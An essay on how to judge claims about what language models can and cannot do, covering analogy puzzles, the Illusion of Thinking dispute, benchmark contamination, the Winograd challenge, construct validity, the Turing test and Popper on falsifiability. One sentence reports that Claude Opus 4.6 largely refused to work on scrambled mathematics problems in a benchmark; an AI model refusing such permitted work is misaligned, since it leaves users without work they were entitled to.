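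A skeptic could object that the models learned something new from the examples. If so, people may also have learned something from their training. Either way, the original result couldn't show that people had a grammatical ability that the models lacked. Nested sentences are also the standard example of people's performance falling short of their competence.

A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In a typical letter puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this and on several other kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then tried letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, in which "the next letter" means the next one in the new order. The models did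 worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. That reading is reasonable, because someone who understands the idea of moving two places along should be able to apply it to any ordered list, whereas a model that has seen the ordinary alphabet countless times might succeed with that alphabet and still fail with another.

Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the scrambled version also tests counting. The solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count unreliably unless they can run a program to do it. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They point out that people must also keep track of how many steps to take, but can glance back at the printed alphabet, which makes the extra demand easier for them.

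The two sides disagree about whether locating items in a new list is part of analogical reasoning or a separate task that this test happens to require. Millière and Rathkopf would call it separate if the failure came from parts of the model that play no role in its successes, but that can't be determined from scores. It is easier to let the model run a program that looks up positions. If it then solves the scrambled puzzles, counting was the obstacle, and if it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation gains support. Even in the first case, their result would count against the assumption that the models could transfer an analogy to new material unaided.

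### Using people as the standard

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model isn't really competent at a task if it uses a different method from people, even when its answers are correct. They agree that a program that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it would fail on a new sum. But a method that works for all sums is a way of adding, even if people don't add that way.

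They expect the objection that human cognition seems to be the only standard available, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and language models learn from text that humans wrote. They answer that researchers have to begin with human abilities but should use them as a guide to what to look for, without requiring every feature of the human version. They also warn against including the physical mechanism in the definition of an ability. If reasoning by definition takes place in a brain, no computer can reason, whatever experiments show. They would instead compare the procedures that people and machines follow, regardless of what carries them out.

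Critics can still legitimately point to differences in method. Image-recognition programs, for example, tend to go by texture, and many call a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant. This difference matters because it leads to mistakes that someone who knew about the method could have predicted. Such differences are a good reason to test a system more widely, including on cases that people find too easy to bother with, but they don't show in advance that it will fail. Firestone also reports that the programs learned to go by shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture didn't help.

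The human standard can also be too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to criticisms of neural networks. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found a similar problem in benchmarks. They took 30 items from each of nine tests of social, moral and commonsense judgment and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test labeled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant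 definitely supportive.

Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so these figures don't carry over to arithmetic or programming. But on tests like theirs, a model that scores 70% may be answering much as people do, so a critic can't call that score a failure just by assuming that people would score close to 100%.

### Old failures cited as current

A properly conducted test can still mislead readers who don't notice which system was tested. Bowman described this problem in 2021 and called it "underclaiming". One example involves a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took a reading test in which programs answered questions about short passages, and automatically added text to the passages that confused many of the leading programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on one of the altered versions. By 2019,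 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. Yet in 2020, researchers were still citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also measured how old the models in such studies were. In a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from the 2021 NAACL conference, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, released in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. At EMNLP, later in 2021, it was two years. Ten papers is a small sample, and careful analysis takes time, but models could change a lot in three years. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning when it had only a few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. A reader who surveys the research will therefore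 tend to compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones.

Published tests still lag somewhat behind model releases. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues published a set of puzzle experiments that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 14 months earlier, along with newer models.

Test sets built from one model's mistakes cause similar confusion, because models that resemble it also score lower on them. Bowman found papers that cited such scores as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the researchers had picked the items.

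Bowman also worried about the practical effects. Critics may hope that stressing a system's weaknesses will discourage companies from using it harmfully. But a company that can see the system working has little reason to trust people who say it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an especially controversial attempt to find a limit by making problems harder until models failed. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

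- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line change places, in at least (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
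- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without extended working. On small puzzles these versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room to write more.

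Two further results seemed to count strongly against the models. Including the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt didn't help, even though the models then only had to carry it out. Claude also made about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle but only about four in River Crossing, where the three-pair version takes just 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

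National newspapers covered the paper, and some critics treated it as conclusive proof that the models don't reason. By 10 June, Lawsen (2025) had replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out a plain mistake. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested the models on such puzzles and scored them zero.

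Lawsen's argument about Tower of Hanoi was weaker. A model's answer has a maximum length, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, but most of the models failed before nine. An earlier version of the reply had put the ceiling at six or seven disks, close to where the failures began, by assuming that models write out the complete list of moves at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the figure and argued instead that the models choose to stop early, since some had written that they were cutting the list short to save space. Lawsen said the general conclusion was unchanged, but it had lost much of its support because the corrected ceiling no longer predicted where the models would fail.

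Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted there were too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the method. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for such famous puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared the appeal to software to a student's objection to doing integration by hand in an exam when a computer could do it. They wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself, which writing a program doesn't show.

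The revised paper answers the objection about length well. With eight disks the solution takes 255 moves, but the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that had merely run out of room would have made correct moves until it stopped. Shojaee and colleagues also repeated the tests on DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed. They dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, saying that the larger boat these need changes the structure of the problem, but didn't say outright that the original versions were impossible. They added that their finding stood because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

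In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the two disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached, so the length of the full answer no longer mattered. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of it working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Output limits therefore can't fully explain the failures, contrary to Lawsen's claim.

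The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. That solution is long but repetitive, since two pairs can cross and one pair can row back each time. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work. The model had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the version that most of Apple's models had failed. So a failure that Shojaee and colleagues had offered as evidence about reasoning models in general did not occur in another reasoning model from the same year.

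That leaves Tower of Hanoi. Because each additional disk doubles the number of moves, a very small rate of error can look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability and one mistake ruins the attempt:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
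| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

In this simplified calculation, the model uses the right method throughout. Making it ten times more reliable delays the collapse by only about three disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors don't follow such a simple rule, because mistakes within one answer are related. In their theory, small inaccuracies build up in the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier words. The model gives a wrong answer once the total crosses a threshold. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

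*a* = Prob(*E*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *E*<sub>*q*</sub><sup>2</sup> < *τ*<sup>2</sup>),

where *τ* is the threshold, *q* is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and each *E* is a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops. In practice the formula has two numbers to adjust for each model and prompt, namely *q* and a rate of noise.

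Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and gave the models a simple rule for each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve the formula predicted. Since the models didn't have to find a solution, Raju and Netrapalli concluded that the collapse came from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It worked again when the prompt prescribed one method.

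A good fit doesn't prove that the theory describes what happens inside a model, and many theories could produce a falling curve with two adjustable numbers. Their last experiment is more persuasive. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place value, by rewriting the numbers as polynomials, to make the right digits easier to pick out. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given a plain prompt. Flash could evidently do longer multiplications than its first scores suggested.

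Raju and Netrapalli agree with Apple's team that models given the correct procedure still couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of steps. This weakness matters to anyone who needs long, exact work done without a program. But it is poor evidence that the models can't reason, much as a slip in the 40th line of a long calculation doesn't show that a person can't add.

Newer models have shown the same pattern on larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy was high on easy versions but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They infer that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because they assume that a system that truly reasoned would get worse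 gradually. But they also note that small errors compound over a long solution, and the table shows that this produces an abrupt drop even when the method stays the same. The models they tested are also older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results are weak evidence of where the best systems now fail.

### When a failure counts

Some failures remain after these checks. Firestone describes an experiment by Junkyung Kim and colleagues on nine image-recognition networks. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but performed at or barely above chance when telling whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The pictures and the form of the answers were alike in all these tasks, so neither could explain why the networks failed at only one of them. This is strong evidence that those networks, trained in that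 way, couldn't learn the relation, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion about all networks of the type.

A failed test counts against an ability only if the test is sound. Its problems must have solutions, and its official answers must be ones that competent people would accept. If the claim compares machines with people, both need similar instructions, practice and ways of answering. Identical conditions aren't always the fairest, though, because a printed alphabet that a person can glance at may be little help to a model.

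Someone must also have tried seriously to get the best out of the system, using several prompts, a few examples and enough room to work through the problem. Whether the system may use tools depends on the claim being tested. A calculator would spoil a test of mental arithmetic, but a test that bans calculators is poor evidence of whether a model could do an accountant's job. People can disagree about this in good faith, as they have over the harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. A skeptic can't try every possible prompt, so after a reasonable effort it is up to those who still believe in the ability to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps, as Lampinen did with nested sentences.

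A claim about what current models can't do must rest on tests of current models. Anyone who cites an older result should give the model's name and the date, as in "Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at large Tower of Hanoi puzzles in 2025," which will stay true even if later models succeed. The broader claim that "reasoning models can't plan" may already be out of date.

Finally, the failure should recur on tests that require the same ability but differ in other ways. Testing several sizes of Tower of Hanoi isn't enough, because they all require a long list of exact moves. Sudoku is a better second test, because a completed grid has only 81 digits, however hard the puzzle. If a model fails at both, the length of the final answer can't be the shared cause. If it fails only at Tower of Hanoi, it probably has trouble carrying out a long procedure, and a skeptic should claim only that.

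## When a passed test does not show the ability

A pass can also be misleading. A pupil who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and so can one who notices that the longest answer is usually right. People who discount an AI system's pass tend to argue, similarly, that the model had seen the questions, that the questions contained clues to their answers, that its builders had prepared it for that one test, or that the test never measured the ability it was named after. All of these have happened, and researchers have measured how much they affected results in particular cases.

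### Arithmetic problems the models may have seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training material. Developers gather so much text from the web that published benchmarks end up in it even when nobody means to cheat.

GSM8K, one of the most widely used benchmarks, consists of about 8,500 school word problems that need several steps of basic arithmetic. As scores rose, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But a model whose score fell from 80% to 72% would still solve most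 of the problems it couldn't have seen.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues built the benchmark GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and making 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who can work out the price of 12 apples should also be able to work out the price of 17 pears. But the 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. In a harder variant, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

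Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models. They objected that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a hard problem is likely to stay hard whatever the names in it. They therefore fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*

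Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a rewritten one, and *u* allows the 100 problems to differ in difficulty. A negative *b* means that a model is less likely to answer correctly after rewriting. The effect of rewriting was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models. The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range hadn't increased significantly. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

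They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to find out what was going wrong. A small Microsoft model, phi-2, stopped losing accuracy on the rewritten problems when it could write a program to do the sums, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data. A non-significant result doesn't prove that accuracy didn't drop, especially with only 100 original problems. All 20 models were also fairly small. But the original conclusion, which covered language models in general, needed stronger evidence than this.

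Later tests suggest that rewriting problems hurts strong models much less. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared logical errors on original and altered GSM8K problems. The gap was 6% for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, but only about 1% for GPT-4o, and two other small models did slightly better on the altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording, and irrelevant additions caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini.

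In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. They disguised the problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid, and told the models how to undo nearly all of the disguises. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller models that anyone can download. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because the model refused to work on the scrambled text, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

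These results count against the idea that the best models recognise only the familiar wording of a problem. They don't rule out memorised answers, because Golikov and colleagues left the numbers and solutions unchanged. A model that unscrambled a well-known problem could still remember its answer. The large drops also don't show that the smaller models can't do the mathematics, since those models may have failed to read the question.

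### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Researchers sometimes design a test to prevent tricks. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one to replace Turing's imitation game, now known as the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, published the following year, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that Turing's test requires a machine to lie about itself when asked how tall it is, lets it dodge difficult questions with jokes, and may leave two judges disagreeing about the same conversation. Programs that won the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, got through five-minute chats largely on canned small talk.

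Levesque and colleagues instead proposed a set of short questions with two possible answers. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to choose which object "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Each question belongs to a pair like this, named after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and the machine gets one of the two at random. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%. Levesque and colleagues also tried to make the questions "Google-proof", so that simply counting which words occur together would not give the answer. They thought that people answer using their knowledge of objects, motives and so on, and that a machine would need the same knowledge.

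They preferred to claim that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people, and they left open whether it would really be thinking. They were less clear about whether statistical methods were acceptable. In one passage they wrote that if statistics gathered from large amounts of text worked better than programmed knowledge, "so be it", but in another they said that a system using statistics alone would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test". If a statistical system passed, both its builders and its critics could quote them in support.

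Other researchers had doubts from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reprints an email that Hofstadter sent in February 2011. He predicted that clever engineers would find "brute-force techniques" for this narrow task without making progress on understanding. In 2012, an audience member at a conference asked the challenge's designers whether a success would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013, another researcher suggested that systems be required to explain their answers.

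The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016, with 60 pronoun problems in its first round. Most of the six entries were prepared for the test, with just the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The best entry scored 58%, so the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

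Three years later, language models succeeded. Researchers took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on thousands of pronoun problems. In May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions. By November, another team had reached 90.1% on the same set, compared with about 95% for people.

Some of the questions did contain shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Since people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, a model could choose the roof without following the story. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such questions among the 273, or 13.6%. That isn't enough to explain the scores, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest at random would average only 57%. Memorisation doesn't explain every high score either,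 because in June 2019 one model scored 89% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from an unpublished collection.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that subtler flaws had inflated the results, including lenient scoring and knowledge picked up from the training sets. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Their experiments covered models given extra training on the task, so the findings don't apply to later models that answer without it.

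Two of the challenge's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later reviewed its outcome in a paper with Kocijan and others. They accepted that models had largely overcome the challenge as first stated. They also said that Hofstadter and the other early critics had been right and their own assumption wrong, because a system can work out what a pronoun refers to without being able to use common sense more generally. They now doubted that any collection of short questions of one type could test common sense, and suggested longer tasks with free-form answers, although these would be harder to mark.

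That is a concession, so the charge of moving the goalposts doesn't fit. They supported their separate claim that common sense was still missing with mistakes made by the chatbots, speech transcription systems and robots of the time. Those mistakes don't show whether the models of 2026 lack common sense.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

The designers of the Winograd challenge had discovered a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. It applies equally to "reasoning" or "common sense" in a language model.

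Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers deal with this problem in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for mentions of benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A language model then removed unsuitable papers, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand. They kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about every paper.

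About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the concepts they defined, such as harmlessness, were disputed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from material that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of theirs that way. This can subtly distort a test. The AIME, for instance, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score doesn't show that a model could handle awkward ones. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and just 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

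A paper that offers no such evidence may still describe a good test, so we can't tell from these counts how many benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The experts also had to use judgment, and when two of them read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K, one of their examples, is a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores. They object to treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

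Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the problem in the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Two tests of reasoning should rank the models in much the same order, and the match should be closer than between a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge. It often wasn't. They also looked at answers to individual questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

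*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *d*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. Giving each model separate values of *θ* for reasoning and knowledge predicted its answers hardly any better than giving it one value for both.

This doesn't mean that reasoning and knowledge are the same. Good students often do well in both history and physics, and a generally stronger model may do better on everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. But outscoring other models on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular.

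A clear example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Across the models tested, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias. A company that reports a higher BBQ accuracy may therefore have built a model that reasons better but is just as biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish when they release a model.

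How a test is marked can matter as much as its subject. In one comparison, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models alike better than a shared topic did. But some benchmarks passed their checks. Tests of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests agreed with each other and ranked models in nearly the opposite order to tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, as their designers had intended.

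### Block's lookup table and the Turing test

Some people reject a test because they think even an honest pass could not show that a system has the ability. The philosopher Ned Block made this kind of argument about the Turing test in 1981. According to Ying and colleagues, the debate over whether human-like behaviour is enough for intelligence goes back at least that far.

Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length. The list would be enormous but finite. After each message from the judge, a machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers just by looking up replies. Block concluded that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, so intelligence can't consist in passing the test.

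Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, 30 turns would give 10<sup>90</sup> possible conversations, far more than the 10<sup>80</sup> or so atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, but he was attacking a definition, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Levesque and colleagues, discussing a similar argument by the philosopher John Searle, thought it highly unlikely that a system without understanding could behave so well and still fit inside the universe. So Block's argument shows that a pass doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that a real machine that passes probably lacks it. A language model is far too small to store all those conversations, so it must produce its replies in some other way.

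In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published an experiment close to Turing's design. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They ran the experiment once with students and once with paid participants online. Some of the models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time, so judges chose it more often than the real person. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 passed 56% of the time, about as often as the people it was compared with. Two systems included for comparison scored much lower. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks back into questions, passed 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which was not told to play a character,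 passed 21% of the time.

Someone who had agreed with Block since 1981 could dismiss this result without moving the goalposts, because they had said decades earlier that a pass wouldn't be enough. Someone who accepted the Turing test until 2025 and only then took up Block's argument may also be right, since adopting an argument late doesn't make it worse, but they should admit that the machine met their earlier standard. Because Block's view makes intelligence depend on how a machine produces its answers, people who hold it have to look inside the machine for evidence and can't treat its mistakes in conversation as decisive.

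Many other complaints about the Turing test were also old by 2025, including those of Levesque and colleagues about deception and short conversations. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that most of them misrepresent Turing. On Gonçalves's account, Turing meant the imitation game mainly as a thought experiment, and the focus on how easily programs can fool people came from Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Gonçalves also holds that Turing would have been content to begin with chess, but critics including Professor Jefferson dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and insisted on language. If that is right, the test was a concession to skeptics, and it is harder for anyone who shares their view to say now that conversation was always a poor criterion.

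Gonçalves also argues that Turing excluded machines built specially to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing described arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result as "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves accepts that language models now pass the test, but this condition complicates Jones and Bergen's result. Without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed as human only about 36% of the time. Much of its success at seeming human therefore came from a prompt written for the test, although its command of English came from general training. A defender could answer that companies train chatbots to sound like helpful assistants, so the prompt merely removed an obstacle. Both points are fair, and the experiment is better evidence that GPT-4.5 can hold a short, humanlike conversation than it is for any broader claim.

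### When "it was in the training data" explains too much

Enthusiasts have a good reply to skeptics who blame every success on contamination. Outsiders can rarely search a leading model's training data, which are so vast that they probably contain something similar to any given question. If every resemblance counts as contamination, no result could be evidence of ability. The same standard would rule out human students' exam results, because exam questions usually resemble the exercises students practised on.

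A skeptic can make the explanation testable by saying what the model supposedly copied. If it memorised particular answers, it should do much worse on held-out questions, which its developers have never seen and its training data never contained. Scores did drop on GSM1k, a test of this kind, but only to a limited extent. Held-out questions don't stay fresh forever, though. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep whatever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, so systems gradually come to fit it even if no answers leak. They recommend withholding some questions and adding a distinctive string of characters to a benchmark's files so that developers can find and remove them from training data.

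A skeptic may think that the model learned a fixed solution to a familiar type of problem. If so, the model should score lower on new versions with different numbers or an irrelevant detail. The skeptic should say beforehand how large a drop would support this explanation, and make sure that the new versions aren't simply harder. A small drop would then count against the explanation.

The most demanding test is a problem that nobody has solved before. A model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist, and AI systems have now proved several well-known open conjectures. A skeptic can object that the techniques were in the training data, which will often be true, but human mathematicians also learn their techniques from earlier papers. Such a proof rules out copying only for that problem, and the same model may still have memorized the answers to a medical exam whose questions have been online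 for years.

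## Telling a justified change of criterion from an evasive one

People tend to look for leaked answers, shortcuts and other flaws in a test only after a machine has passed it. An honest critic and an evasive one may therefore raise the same objection at the same time, so you can't tell them apart by timing. Philosophers of science have long faced a similar problem. When an observation seems to refute a theory, supporters can nearly always find a way to keep the theory, but only some of those ways are justified.

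### Claims that lose their content

The British philosopher Antony Flew gave the best-known example of an evasive change of criterion. A Scot reads in the newspaper about a sex criminal in an English town and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about a man in Aberdeen who has done something worse. He then says that no true Scotsman would do such a thing, when he ought to withdraw the claim or perhaps limit it to most Scots.

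The reader's first claim, about how people in Scotland behave, was false. He replaces it with one that can't be false, because doing the deed is enough to show that a man isn't a true Scotsman. The new claim gives no information about how people in Scotland behave, but he presents it as if he had never been wrong.

Adding "real" or "genuine" to a claim about AI can also change the criterion. A critic might say that no machine can write a poem, and then, when a machine writes one, reply that it isn't real poetry. The word is harmless if the critic can name something that real poems have and this one lacks, and if a reader who doesn't know who wrote the poem could check for it. If the only objection is that a machine wrote it, the critic has defined poetry as something people write and is no longer making a claim about what machines can do.

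A claim can also lose its content a little at a time. Flew's *Theology & Falsification* (1950) describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. He then says nobody can feel or smell the gardener either. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none at all. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and proposed asking religious believers what event they would count as a disproof.

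An AI enthusiast can end up in the believer's position. Suppose she says that a model can plan. When it fails a planning puzzle, she blames the prompt. When it fails with better prompts, she says that it needed more time, and then that puzzles involve the wrong kind of planning. Any of these explanations might be correct, and researchers have sometimes found and removed such obstacles. But if she would explain away every possible failure, the ability she describes makes no difference to what the model does. Similarly, if a skeptic says that models lack understanding but expects them to do everything that a system with understanding would do, the supposed lack makes no difference to their behavior.

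### Popper on rescuing a theory

Karl Popper became interested in the problem as a student in Vienna in 1919. He recalled in *Science* (1957) that he once told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

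Popper noticed that Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. In Adler's terms, the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's followers could explain both men just as well. Popper considered this a weakness, because a theory that fits everything people might do gains no support from what they actually do. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers would have refuted the theory if they had found no such shift in 1919.

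A critic who explains a language model's answers in Adler's manner, attributing every right one to memorised text and every wrong one to a lack of understanding, can't learn anything from them. Neither can an enthusiast who does the same by crediting right answers to the model's intelligence and blaming wrong ones on the prompt.

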